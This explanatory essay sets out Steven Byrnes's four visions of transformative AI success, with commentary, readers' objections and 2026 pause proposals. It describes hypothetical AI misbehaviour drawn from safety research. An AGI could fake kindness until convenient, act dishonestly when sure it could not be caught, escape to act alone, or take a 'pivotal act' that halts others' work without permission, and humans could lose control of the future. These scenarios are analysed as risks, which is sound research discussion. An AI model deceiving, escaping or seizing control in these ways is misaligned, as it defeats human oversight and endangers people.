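# Steven Byrnes's "Four visions of Transformative AI success" and what each vision implies for strategy

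## The question Byrnes asked

In January 2024, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes published "Four visions of Transformative AI success" on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about the risks of advanced AI takes place, and on its sister site for technical research, the Alignment Forum. He asked what future people have in mind when they work on making transformative AI turn out well, and proposed four answers: AIs that do what humans ask of them, AIs that act on their own judgement, enhanced human brains, and a future in which nobody builds the technology at all. For each answer, he described what its supporters tend to assume, who they are, what research or policy it calls for, and what worried him about it, giving his own opinions throughout.

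Byrnes is a physicist by training. He finished a doctorate at Berkeley in 2012 on solar cells, lasers and physical chemistry, spent three years as a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, and then worked until 2021 at Draper, a nonprofit laboratory in the Boston area, where his projects ranged from atomic clocks to brain-computer interfaces. He pursued AI safety in his spare time until a donor gave him a grant to spend a year on it. He said when announcing the grant that he would study what algorithm the human brain runs and apply the answer to the safety of future AI. He has worked full time on AI safety since March 2021, at first on grants and now as a research fellow at Astera, a foundation in California. As he says in the post, his own project belongs to the second of the four visions.

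### The terms

Transformative AI, or TAI, is AI powerful enough to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. According to the survey *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk*, the research group Epoch makes this comparison, while Holden Karnofsky, who long helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, speaks more loosely of AI that brings a "qualitatively different future". Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone reviewed four definitions in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. Their own definition requires a change that is practically irreversible and broad enough to affect most important aspects of life. All these definitions describe TAI by its effects, without specifying how it works inside or who controls it. The people Byrnes describes disagree on both points.

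Byrnes uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can work out unfamiliar things and carry through large projects without human help. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a short set of questions and answers for a broad audience, he gives the example of an AI that receives some seed capital and an instruction to found a company, and does so as skilfully as the best human chief executive working remotely. Its owner could run millions of copies for ten cents an hour each. He was definite that neither ChatGPT nor any other existing system was AGI. One reader answered that the difference is a matter of degree, and that today's systems will come to look like a new intelligent species once they have longer memory, better reasoning and a robot body. Byrnes replied that he was not writing for people who already pictured the future that way. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI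 Safety"*, from January 2026, he still held that the AI systems of the day were not AGI, and that a focus on benchmarks and "book smarts" hid large gaps in their ability to plan and act over long periods by themselves.

Those systems are mostly large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind today's chatbots and agents. An LLM first learns to predict the next token, which is roughly a word, in passages from an enormous body of writing. *AI Safety 101*, an introductory text, gives OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example. Developers then adjust the model to make it useful.

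Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, or goals that are good. These can differ, since the makers may intend something bad or may not know what they ought to want. In *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of his series on brain-like AGI, Byrnes uses the first definition, under which an AGI's motivations should be the ones its designers had in mind.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns to act in ways that gain more reward, and a reward function determines how much reward it gets for what happens. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes argues that the human brain has a reward function centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, under which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good, and that every human desire, including compassion and the love of justice, comes from it directly or indirectly. An AGI built on the same principles would have a slot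 for a reward function in its source code, where programmers could write anything. Nobody knows what they should write there, and if they got it wrong, the AGI would not care whether people lived or died.

Even a good rule might not be enough. *The alignment problem*, an earlier version of the alignment chapter, separates two requirements, either of which an AI can fail to meet. The reward function has to reward what the designers want, and the system's estimate of a plan's value has to match the reward the plan would actually bring.

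### Four answers

With these terms in hand, the four visions are short to state:

- Vision 1, helper AIs. AIs do what their human supervisors have in mind, and people remain the ones who decide what the work is for.
- Vision 2, autonomous AIs. AIs live in the world and do what they judge best, whether or not a person has asked for it. The hope is that their judgement is good.
- Vision 3, supercharged biological brains. People become much more capable themselves, through enhancement of the brain or by "merging" with AI.
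- Vision 4, don't build TAI. Humanity holds off, for a time or for good.

In the comments, Byrnes explained why he divided the visions as he did. He was discussing whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain detailed enough to think as that person does. He had put it under Vision 2. A reader thought it belonged with enhanced brains under Vision 3, because an accurate emulation of a person deserves exactly as much trust as that person. Byrnes answered that the reader was asking why one should trust the AI, whereas he was asking "what should I be working on (or funding, or whatever) and why".

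By that standard, the presence of living neurons is a sharp and useful boundary between merging people with machines and emulating brains. Merging requires extremely ambitious research on brain-computer interfaces, and a map of all the connections in a human brain would help only slightly. Emulation depends on that map and hardly needs the interfaces. It would also benefit from sealed simulations for testing a digital mind before its release, which would do nothing for merging. Two people could therefore agree entirely on how far to trust an emulated person and still want to fund different research.

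The question therefore matters in practice even for people who never ask it. A researcher who picks a project, or a foundation that picks a grantee, is betting on some picture of how things turn out well, and work that is central to one picture can be marginal to another. *What does success look like*, a separate LessWrong post, grants that spreading bets is sensible and that avoiding failure remains important, but warns that individuals easily slip into working from stories about failure because those stories are more motivating. It argues that if humanity does succeed, the reason will probably be that somebody had an actual plan and other people followed it.

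### Stepping stones and end states

People who favour the same vision may want it for different lengths of time, and helper AIs are the clearest case. In Byrnes's account, a minority of their supporters want humans to give instructions and AIs to carry them out indefinitely. More see helper AIs as a safe way to reach autonomous AIs or some other outcome. Under this plan, people in the near future would use the helpers to solve the technical problems of alignment, build better institutions, or just plan the next step.

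The first group wants helper AIs as an end state, so it has to explain how people will stay in charge for centuries despite every temptation to let the AIs decide more. The second group wants them as a stepping stone, for say, a decade, and has to explain what people should achieve in that time and why they could not do it without helpers. The other visions divide in the same way. Enhanced humans might be the superintelligent beings of the future, or they might only be needed to solve alignment. Some opponents of building TAI want it never to be built, while others only want to delay it. Anyone who holds one of these visions as a stepping stone also needs a second vision for what comes afterward, or at least a reason for leaving that choice to others.

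### An earlier attempt

Others had tried to describe success before Byrnes. On 28 June 2022 Hobbhahn, Räuker and colleagues published *What success looks like*, modelled on "What failure looks like", a well-known post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. They had noticed that writing on AI risk contained far more scenarios in which things go wrong than right. They quoted Karnofsky, who saw "a big vacuum when it comes to well-thought-through visions" of a realistic best case. Karnofsky thought AI companies, and perhaps key people in government, could quickly come to endorse such a vision, and that this would easily be worth billions of dollars of philanthropic money.

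Hobbhahn and colleagues answered with six scenarios, grouped by what brings about success. In two of them, alignment causes little trouble, either because it is much easier than expected or because the first transformative AI happens, by luck, to follow its operators' intentions fairly well. In three others, alignment is hard and people solve it together. In one of these, companies and governments combine so many tests, alarms and off switches that no AI evades them all. In another, an AI at a trading firm crashes the stock market, and the outcry leads to strict regulation and time for research. In the third, the United States and China recognise a shared interest and restrict development until an international project has built something safe. In the last of the six scenarios, a single government-led programme, modelled on the Apollo missions, gets far enough ahead to spend heavily on safety.

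They would have liked alignment to be easy but did not think it likely. They considered regulation after an accident "somewhat unlikely", but more likely than either easy alignment or the combination of safeguards. They used the scenarios mainly to find levers, and most of the post lists these, from international treaties and the monitoring of computing power to whistleblower protection and "red teams" that search a system for faults. A table matches each scenario with the levers that matter most to it.

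The six scenarios differ in how the world gets through the transition, but they roughly agree that the result is powerful, aligned AI. They mostly leave open what that AI is then supposed to do. One reader objected that a full success story should cover what happens if the first aligned systems belong to bad actors, or to well-meaning ones with no idea what to do with them. The reply was that the criticism was fair, but covering every problem would have made the post much longer. Another reader asked how stable these successes would be. The reply was a guess that the most realistic outcome is a mixture of approaches that never feels fully stable, something like the world's present arrangements for nuclear weapons "but on steroids".

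Byrnes sorted by the questions those scenarios leave open, namely whether the technology exists and, if it does, who or what makes the decisions. One scenario can fit more than one of his categories, so a reader can use both schemes. The agreement between the United States and China, for instance, begins as a version of "not yet", and the AI that eventually comes out of it might be a helper or might act for itself. Byrnes says much less about causes, so someone who accepts one of his visions learns what research it needs but gets little help estimating how likely governments or companies are to go along.

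The shortage that Karnofsky complained of persisted in 2026, when *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that the question of what to aim for had received comparatively little attention. The post suggests this is because nearly all value systems count extinction or mass suffering as a disaster, while people disagree widely about what flourishing would be. It also has a version of the stepping stone, the "waypoint" future, in which humanity keeps its options open until it is in a better position to choose. Its sharpest criticism of the positive visions it reviews is that they tend to describe the final outcome and leave out the dangerous period before it.

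### The warnings and the recommendation

Byrnes warned at the start of his post that it is full of oversimplifications and that the four visions are caricatures, though he hoped they would still be a useful starting point for certain purposes. He added in the comments that Visions 1 and 2 differ in several respects. A person's position may therefore match one of them on the design of the AI and the other on its goals, so his placing of named people and companies is best read as a rough guide to where they lean.

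His second warning is that the post contains jargon and unexplained assumptions. He wrote it for people who already knew the AGI safety literature and accepted its widely shared assumptions. For example, he shares the fear that TAI could kill everyone but does not argue for it in the post, and the disagreements he discusses are mostly among people who accept that premise.

Byrnes also recommended that the AI safety community put more direct effort into technical work that prepares for Vision 2, a world of autonomous AIs. He was talking about where the next researcher or grant should go, and he did not ask people to drop their work on the other visions. He was not urging anyone to bring about such a world, either. He had mixed feelings about whether it was desirable and disliked a good deal about it, but he thought it would probably come regardless, perhaps with only a few years' notice. He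 has remained pessimistic about the alternative, keeping AI under human control. In July 2026, in *Will almost all future companies eventually be founded and run by autonomous AIs?*, he called it an unprecedented global challenge, "if it's even possible at all".

The recommendation favours the kind of work Byrnes does, so his arguments for it deserve careful examination. He has also followed it. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, he reports that he had reached diminishing returns on the neuroscience of compassion and other social drives, and had turned to applying what he knew directly to the alignment problem. He describes progress as much slower than in 2024, like wading through mud "waist deep".

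## Visions 1 and 2: AI that follows instructions and AI that acts on its own judgement

People who hope for helper AIs mostly expect transformative AI to resemble today's large language models, only better. *Four visions of Transformative AI success* says they usually also assume that progress will be gradual, that powerful AI will need enormous amounts of computing, and that a few large developers will train and run it while many other businesses pay for access. Byrnes placed OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture in this camp, along with Christiano, Open Philanthropy and, he thought, most safety researchers who come from machine learning. People in the camp don't necessarily share all these assumptions. One reader believed that Christiano puts the chance that transformative AI will get most of its abilities from the kind of training LLMs have now at less than 50%.

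The research agenda follows from these assumptions, because a supervisor who gives instructions to an LLM needs to know what it is doing and how to correct it. Interpretability researchers look inside a model to learn how it produces its outputs. Others work on scalable oversight, which aims to supervise tasks too difficult for a person to check unaided, or on process-based supervision, which judges the steps an AI takes as well as the result. Byrnes places most of this work under Vision 1, along with much of AI governance: tests of what models can do, company policies that tie stronger safeguards to more capable models, treaties requiring government approval for very large training runs, and the use of liability and antitrust law to reward safety.

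Requiring approval for training runs depends especially heavily on the assumptions. It works only if dangerous AI needs a huge amount of computing and few enough developers can afford it for inspectors to keep track of them. If somebody found a way to train equally powerful AI on modest hardware, regulators would be watching the wrong projects.

### Helpers as a permanent arrangement

*What Success Might Look Like*, a 2025 post on the Substack *Working Through AI*, argues for keeping helper AIs permanently, which is a less common position. In its story, Alice runs a company that owns a superintelligence called SuperMind, and her assistant, Bob, is one of SuperMind's billions of copies. Alice cannot follow her company's research, so Bob spends the night working out how to explain it. In the morning he shows her interactive models, which she questions for hours before settling on the decisions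 she has to make. She only needs to know how the work will affect her world, not how it is done, much as a shopper can tell that a product is broken without knowing how to make one.

The post favours keeping people able to change what AIs aim at over choosing one account of human values for AIs to follow forever. Human values are vague and keep changing, so a fixed account would have to hold up in circumstances its writers never imagined. If somebody finds one that works, people can still adopt it later. In Alice's world, an international institution run by humans sets rules for nearly all powerful AIs. Users cannot override some of these rules, such as never making a dangerous pathogen. Within the rules, an AI's main goal is to follow instructions. People and other companies' AIs constantly rate its behaviour, sometimes long afterwards, so it gains little by flattering the user.

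The story assumes that people have already solved the technical side of alignment and that countries trust one another enough that none is preparing for war. The post offers it as something to aim for rather than a prediction. Even under these assumptions, Alice is a weak point. If she stopped paying attention, the AIs would run everything well for a long time, but if everyone in her position did the same, the system would eventually fail. The international institution also has to police companies that try to move faster by no longer trying to understand their AIs. So even if the AIs are obedient, human control lasts only as long as some authority can keep people from giving it away.

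### Difficulties with helpers

Byrnes fears that competition would erode human control over AI. He sees no sharp line between a helper and an autonomous AI, because people have less control over their AIs when they understand less of what the AIs are doing. If one company lets its AIs make fast decisions for reasons nobody can follow, while a rival insists on checking, the first company has the advantage and ends up with more resources. As this happens across the economy, the typical level of human supervision could quickly drop to zero, even if hardly anyone wanted it to.

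Byrnes also thinks people can hide the problem from themselves. They assume extremely close human supervision when considering whether helper AIs will be safe, then later assume enormous speed and intuitions drawn from massive experience when considering whether those AIs can compete. These assumptions may not both hold for the same AI, because one that waits for a person to approve every step loses most of the benefit of its speed. Alice's company avoids this inconsistency by having AIs check one another instead of relying on close human checking, but that weakens the claim that humans are in control.

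Obedient AIs also serve whoever instructs them. Byrnes gives the example of Vladimir Putin with a brilliant and loyal assistant, and adds the optimistic reply that Putin's opponents would have such assistants too. He does not say which consideration matters more. But he strongly doubts that people with AI helpers could defend themselves against out-of-control AGI, and this is probably his biggest reason for rejecting Vision 1.

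Another difficulty is that a society of helper AIs might rest on slavery. Byrnes points out that this objection could bring the arrangement down even if it is mistaken, because some people would believe it and would campaign for laws to free the AIs or release some themselves. He strongly expects powerful AIs to be conscious, though he calls this view controversial. *What Success Might Look Like* provides for AI rights of some kind, on the grounds that a smart and powerful AI will not appreciate arbitrary treatment. They could not be the same rights people have, because AIs more competent than humans would then end up in charge.

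### What an autonomous AI should try to do

Supporters of Vision 2 expect a different technology. They compare future AI to people, animals and systems such as AlphaStar, which learned to play the strategy game StarCraft II partly by reinforcement learning. They expect this AI to make plans, find solutions nobody had suggested, and keep learning from experience without new training data from humans. A group of such AIs could invent science and technology by themselves, as humanity did. A few of these supporters think the AI must have a robot body, but Byrnes disagrees because people paralysed all their lives can be remarkably intelligent.

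The independence of these AIs is again a matter of degree. Byrnes describes a range from an AI like a servant, which does whatever wins immediate approval, to one that could get along fine without ever meeting a human. Between them, an AI like a parent would care about a person's opinion but overrule it for that person's long-term good. He focuses on fairly extreme cases because they show the main problem most clearly.

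Vision 1 has a clear goal, which is for the AI to try to do whatever its supervisor has in mind. The AI can infer most of that from its general knowledge of people and ask about the rest. The autonomous AI of Vision 2 will constantly face decisions where this rule doesn't help. There may be no human to ask, or no time to ask. The decision may depend on science that no human has learned. It may even be so strange that people would not know what they wanted after a full explanation, or would be wrong about it.

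Byrnes gave two examples in reply to a reader who had stressed how long helper AIs might work without human contact. In the first, an AI invents a better solar cell by the same kind of research a human team would do. It rents a laboratory, applies for permits, orders parts and runs experiments with robots, all without help. Despite this practical freedom, it is close to Vision 1, because its makers wanted a better solar cell and it is trying to give them one. In the second, religious fundamentalists build an AI that notices the error in their beliefs and talks them out of their faith. This AI only thinks and chats, and has no physical control over its own off switch. Byrnes places it much nearer Vision 2 because it formed its own view of what is good for its makers and acted on it, though they had no wish to question their beliefs.

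The examples also show the difference between two kinds of value learning. Narrow value learning means learning what a person wants in a given task, and Byrnes thinks it is enough for the solar-cell AI and for Vision 1 generally. Vision 2 needs ambitious value learning, which means learning values good enough to guide an AI in situations no person foresaw. Byrnes guesses that asking people to judge an AI's behaviour only after long reflection, with weaker AIs helping them think, would be a small step towards this. A fundamentalist who refuses to reconsider his faith will not do the reflecting, and there may be no single fact about what he would want if he did, since different framings of the issue could lead him to different conclusions.

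Byrnes sees the same difficulty in many decisions about politics, institutions and ethics. An AI helper does little good when its owner is wrong about something important, because the owner may never ask its opinion, or may replace it with a more flattering helper. An AI able to reflect for itself could do better. But the example of the fundamentalists is set up so that the AI is right. An AI that can talk people out of their deepest beliefs could also talk them into false ones, and they might have no good way to tell the difference. Byrnes says there is "a big 'if'" about whether such reflection goes well.

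### Proposed routes

Some researchers pursue ambitious value learning directly. A related idea is coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought further. Byrnes knew of few people working toward either, though he believed the research group Orthogonal was aiming at the latter. Most value-learning researchers have the more modest aims of Vision 1. An AI meant to set up a long period of human deliberation and then obey the result would still need good motives of its own from the start, because it would have to build institutions and make many decisions before there was any result to obey.

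Whole brain emulation starts from a person whose motives people already trust. Developers would emulate unusually decent humans, then make the emulations more capable by speeding them up or adding virtual neurons. If humans can make decisions that lead to a good future, in principle their emulations can too, and if humans can't, no plan will help. Byrnes thinks emulation is unlikely to arrive before AGI. By 2026 he had further doubts, because if brain-like AGI arrived before brain scans, someone would need to invent the scanning technology within months or a couple of years, perhaps using tiny injected machines to map trillions of connections. Getting the emulations to run without dangerous personality changes would take longer still.

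### Brain-like AGI and human social instincts

Byrnes's own project uses ideas about how the brain works but does not try to copy a particular brain. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes his view of the brain as two interacting systems. A learning subsystem acquires knowledge and skills over a lifetime, somewhat like a neural network that starts out untrained. A mostly hardwired steering subsystem provides the goals and rewards that shape this learning. Byrnes wants to find the rewards that lead people to care about one another and adapt them for an AGI's reward function.

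In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he explains why he expects a brain-like AGI to be ruthless without such rewards. LLMs get most of their ability by imitating human writing, and they largely pick up human decency the same way. A brain-like AGI would imitate people only when it had a reason to. Byrnes imagines an observer with no social instincts who sees a man queue and receive ice cream. The observer learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but this knowledge is useful only if the observer already wants some. Watching kind people would likewise teach the AGI how kindness works without making it kind, and it could use that knowledge to fake kindness for as long as it needed to.

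*Two paths forward*, the twelfth chapter of Byrnes's introductory series, contrasts "social-instinct AGIs" with "controlled AGIs", whose designers begin with a specific idea of what the AGI should be trying to do. Designers of social-instinct AGIs give up much of that precision. Byrnes says he could not guess in any detail what such an AGI would want, but he would still be inclined to trust it, as he trusts the next generation of humans without knowing what world they will choose to make.

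After years of work on the neuroscience, Byrnes sketched a possible mechanism in 2024. He later named two of its effects Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think of a friend feeling good and unpleasant to think of the friend suffering. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think of a friend feeling good about oneself in particular, and it leads to pride, a self-image and a wish to follow social norms. Both have hostile counterparts directed at enemies, which Byrnes would leave out of an AGI if he could. Sympathy Reward alone would not be safe, because an AGI that cared only about pleasure might strap everyone to a table and put them on a heroin drip. Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward would restrain the AGI by making it proud of being honest and respecting what people want.

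At the end of 2025, Byrnes still had no solution. In *My AGI safety research*, he reported severe problems with both the controlled path and the social-instincts path. His largest concern about social instincts was that they might have good effects only in an agent that, unlike a superintelligence, runs at human speed, lives among humans and has roughly as much power as they do.

Byrnes examined this concern in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), partly through dialogues between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist observes that people are often honest because they can picture getting caught, but a superintelligence would know when nobody could catch it. The optimist replies that people also take pride in honesty when nobody is watching, and may care how they would look to a cartoon character whose opinion they cannot manipulate. Byrnes concluded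 that such motives can survive extreme differences in power, but only if they arise in a certain way. He also worries that an AGI might feel nothing for humans, or might waste resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Its desire to increase pleasure might also gradually overcome its pride in behaving well, and he does not know how strong each of those two motives should be.

Byrnes thinks the best source of robust honesty may be a dislike of confusion. Someone who loves wine can become proud of knowing about it and start to admire others who do. Similarly, an AGI that hated being confused and delighted in understanding things might become proud of finding the truth and sharing it. Training it only to seek the approval of honest people would be riskier, since seeming honest wins their approval just as well. He is still unsure how this process works in humans.

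Byrnes therefore tentatively favours a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" that studies how to protect the world from dangerous superintelligence and tells people what it finds. He prefers this to an AGI that solves the problem alone, because errors in its values would do less damage while people were still making the decisions. But people might ignore its advice, and if it cared too much about the future, it might escape and act by itself. Byrnes says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but the alternatives seem worse to him. The plan lies between his first two visions because the AGI has its own motives, as in Vision 2, but humans choose what to do.

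Byrnes is still far from a reward function that programmers could write down and test. He plans next to study how differences in innate drives produce different adult personalities, because some people's motives lead them to help with the problem while other people's motives lead them to make it worse.

### Objections to the autonomous future

Byrnes would have misgivings about Vision 2 even if the engineering succeeded. He is fairly confident that once autonomous AIs reach about human level, biological humans will lose their influence over the future within years, except where the AIs choose to consult or protect them. The future would then depend entirely on the AIs' values, a single point of failure. Those values might be bad from the start, or become bad as the AIs reflected, modified themselves and built successors. Humanity would also be handing over the future without asking people,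 most of whom presumably do not want this.

Humans would also lose their economic value, because after AGI machines could do anything a human can, and a worker's mistakes and need for supervision can cost more than the work is worth. Byrnes uses this argument to answer an objection economists might raise from comparative advantage, the principle that a less productive worker can still gain by specialising and trading. His example is a moody seven-year-old, whom a high-tech factory would pay to keep out because he would only cause trouble. Byrnes kept the argument but narrowed the example after a reader pointed out that seven-year-olds routinely worked in earlier centuries and could stock shelves today if law and custom allowed.

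People's survival would then depend on the AIs' decisions. Byrnes compares people in this position to infants, retirees and pets, who often do well because others care about them. This is why compassion matters so much in his research. He is less worried that people would have no purpose, since retirees are generally happy and many people enjoy crossword puzzles and climbing mountains. He worries more about the AIs' own lives. If they are conscious, they might flourish, but computers could also hold vast numbers of suffering minds.

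### Preparing without waiting

Byrnes thinks people should obviously prepare for this future, even if they hate the idea, and whether or not anyone should try to bring it about. It is less clear whether they have to prepare now. Christiano and OpenAI have proposed leaving much of the preparation to future people with helper AIs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, has considered leaving it to humans with enhanced intelligence. Byrnes is willing to try both plans but not to rely on them, because the people they depend on might be only slightly more competent than people today, would have less time, and might not arrive soon enough to help.

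In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes describes how work done now could prove useful. The developers of brain-like AGI will probably begin with obvious reward functions. When a system misbehaves, they will switch it off, change something and try again. This stops working once the AGI is capable enough for a single failure to be catastrophic. If the developers notice in time, they will search the literature for a better reward function, which they will find only if somebody has already done the research. In the scenario he assumed in July 2026, other groups would be at most a year or two behind the first, and possibly only months.

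The case is weaker for anyone who expects LLMs to become AGI. Byrnes guesses that progress from LLM-style training will level off before then, though he conceded in December 2025 that it had not done so yet. He also argues, without relying on this guess, that nobody knows for certain what form AGI will take and that far fewer people are preparing for the brain-like kind than for LLMs.

Byrnes's favoured plan would eventually hand much of the thinking to an AGI, but he thinks humans must basically solve technical alignment before they build it, so the case for starting now still holds. The AGI would be left with only narrower questions about alignment, such as how new technologies might upset the solution. His reason is that an AGI that merely wanted to please people would give them a plan that sounded good. Experts' approval would be a poor test of that plan, since they already disagree about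 which alignment plans would work.

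## Visions 3 and 4: enhanced human brains and not building transformative AI

Vision 3 begins with the hope of making people smarter, which would help if they must solve alignment before anyone builds a brain-like AGI. *Four visions of Transformative AI success* uses "intelligence" loosely here to include creativity, insight, work ethic, communication and anything else that helps people make intellectual progress.

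### Smarter people as a means or an end

In the stepping-stone story, enhanced people only have to solve alignment or find a way to another vision. In the end-state story, they become the superintelligences, perhaps by merging with AI. Byrnes names the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb among advocates of Vision 3. He also suspected, based on an old blog post, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saw helper AIs as a step towards a merger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) seemed to want only the stepping stone and, as far as Byrnes knew in January 2024, had done nothing beyond expressing enthusiasm.

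One route to enhancement is the brain-computer interface, a device that passes signals between neurons and a machine. Neuralink, Kernel and Forest Neurotech were working on such devices. The other routes are biological. Parents using IVF could choose among embryos partly by their genes, gene therapy could alter the brains of adults, and drugs might help a little. Byrnes admitted he did not know the details of the biological routes. He thought neuroscience would probably help with enhancement in general, because understanding how a brain works makes it easier to improve it or connect something to it.

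Byrnes's only objection to the stepping-stone story is that enhancement may come too late or achieve too little. Embryo selection, for example, may be too slow. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away. A child born from an embryo chosen in 2026 would be starting a research career around 2050, at the end of that range. Interfaces and gene therapy could avoid this delay because they could work on people who are already researchers.

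Vision 3 has a bigger problem as an end state. Neurons are slow and a brain can hold only a limited number of them, so Byrnes guesses that even the best enhanced brain would be far less capable than the best AI running on chips. This doesn't matter if enhanced people only have to solve a problem before the AI arrives. But if they are to remain the most capable minds on Earth, somebody has to stop everyone else from building more capable AI, so a permanent version of Vision 3 needs something like a permanent version of Vision 4.

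Merging is supposed to avoid this competition by putting the brain and the AI on the same side. Byrnes thinks it sounds great only if one doesn't think about it too hard. He has never seen a plausible, detailed account of it, though he says he may have failed to understand one. One difficulty, suggested by his argument about silicon, is that if the electronic part of a merged mind thinks much faster and better than the biological part, waiting for the neurons adds little. A merged mind that stops waiting for them is hard to tell apart from an AI.

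### Whether love needs a body

Besides the difference in research, Byrnes gave the reader who wanted to count brain emulations under Vision 3 another reason for limiting it to living neurons. An emulation could run a hundred times faster than a person, and its owners could copy and alter it. Hardly any of this is possible with a living brain, so an emulation would play a very different part in any long-term plan.

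Another reader, a member of the campaign group Pause AI, thought the boundary mattered for moral reasons. This reader cared most about love, caring and family, and believed that these belong to the biological body. The reader thought enhanced humans might change a lot and still value them, but digital minds would not, because they would develop under different pressures. Byrnes replied that people who have been paralysed all their lives can love, and he thought a perfect emulation of such a person's brain, with similar inputs and outputs, would love too. He agreed that people could also build digital minds with nothing like human values.

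The reader answered that a creature that dies easily and needs comfort has good reason to express love, whereas a digital copy would immediately have other concerns, such as switching to a different body. The reader also argued that a person on a steady drip of cocaine would have different values despite having an identical brain, so the mind cannot come from the brain alone. This baffled Byrnes, because cocaine changes people by changing how their brains work. He compared the argument to denying that a car's torque comes from its engine just because the engine would produce less torque at the bottom of the ocean. The reader accepted the comparison but thought it supported their own view, since the engine's surroundings do matter. Byrnes had already said he would not continue the discussion.

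Byrnes is more convincing than the reader about cocaine, and his example of the paralysed person makes it hard to argue that love requires a working body. But he imagined an emulation whose inputs and outputs stay much the same, while the reader asked what would happen to a mind that could copy itself and had no need to fear death. Byrnes later worried that social instincts may work well only in an agent with roughly human speed and power, which is close to the reader's concern.

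### Not yet and not ever

Byrnes describes Vision 4 as an uneasy coalition between people who only want to delay TAI, hoping to solve alignment first, and people who want nobody ever to build it. The second group would rather improve the human world than exchange it for a strange science-fiction future. Both groups fear that TAI could kill everyone.

They also differ in method. Pause AI and similar groups try to build a popular movement. Policy specialists draft legislation, talk to officials and track where advanced chips go. MIRI has sometimes advocated a "pivotal act", in which somebody builds a safe and powerful AI, probably a helper, and uses it to halt everyone else's research without asking permission. Byrnes was not sure how this would work or whether anyone was pursuing it. The early technical work for a pivotal act would be largely the same as for Vision 1, since both require an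 AI that reliably does what its makers want.

Byrnes favours delay, other things being equal. If TAI arrives in 17 years instead of 11, people have six more years to prepare. But delay is not enough by itself, because people need to spend those years on some other plan for making TAI go well. He also believes many popular proposals for delay would accidentally speed TAI up.

*Foom & Doom 1* describes one way this could happen. Byrnes thinks AGI will come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish their papers and code, while campaigners mostly attack LLMs. Researchers trying to replace LLMs with something more powerful can therefore agree with the campaigners and present their own work as the safer alternative, using words such as "controllability" and "robustness". Byrnes believes most of these researchers are sincere but mistaken, and expects them to convince regulators.

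### The case against a permanent ban

Byrnes calls the idea of stopping TAI forever "crazy", because nobody today can know which AI policies will make sense in 50 years, let alone 50,000, and because he thinks a friendly superintelligence would be wonderful. He also doubts that a permanent ban is possible. In 2024 he thought that a single gaming graphics card could probably run a human-level AI if anyone knew the right algorithms, so banning giant training runs would not be enough. Governments would eventually have to either halt progress on algorithms or send police from house to house to confiscate graphics cards. Halting progress would mean restricting publications in AI and neuroscience and even contributions to PyTorch, a machine learning software library. He considered both options so unlikely that arguing about them was a waste of time.

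Governments might also be unable to control training, which has to happen before anyone can run an AI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that roughly one gaming card would be enough to train a human-level AGI from scratch, with a thousandth of the computing that went into LLMs in 2022. Once researchers had developed the method, tens of thousands of actors around the world could use it to train a superintelligence. Knowing the location of every large data centre would then help governments only slightly.

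These figures are guesses. Byrnes bases the first largely on his opinions about which computations the brain performs, and derives the second from it. Both also assume that superintelligence will come from a new kind of AI, not from LLMs. He points out that the plan for a human brain fits into a fairly small genome, yet people invented farming, computers and rockets. This is good evidence that a fairly simple learning algorithm can do such things, but weaker evidence about how much hardware it needs because, as Byrnes stresses, nobody knows how the cortex works. If his estimate is a thousand times too low, training an AGI would take about as much computing as training an LLM did in 2022. Only well-funded developers could afford that then, and inspectors could plausibly have kept track of them. But hardware gets cheaper, so even an error that large would make a ban easier only for some decades.

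One reader objected that a ban would not have to last forever, only until industrial civilisation collapsed from exhausted resources or some other cause, which the reader expected within 200 or 300 years. If that is right, Byrnes's 50,000 years are irrelevant. But the enforcement problem he describes would arise as soon as somebody found the right algorithm, which could happen in the first few decades of the ban. The objection also depends on civilisation never recovering from the collapse, and few supporters of a ban would count that as success.

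### The case for stopping

Supporters of a halt usually describe the danger before discussing whether a halt is feasible. Nate Soares of MIRI says some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2 to 20 per cent and others at over 90. He argues that if engineers gave similar estimates for a bridge collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately. The blogger thezvi reproduces this argument in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, along with Soares's view that human security measures would be futile once AI was seriously improving itself.

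Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, describes a car travelling through thick fog at 90 kilometres an hour, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Nobody knows where the edge is, so the driver would not be safe at 50 either and has to stop.

Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, comes closer to a plan in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The two countries would then negotiate a slowdown lasting many years. The United States would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. This is "not yet" in Byrnes's terms. The time would go to learning how to align a superintelligence, and Lifland doubts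 that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how.

### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers wanted governments and companies to have the option of slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. thezvi praised this approach because it let people sign even if they disagreed about the size of the danger. Soares found the letter too mild, and objected to its opening claim that AI could create a "dramatically better future".

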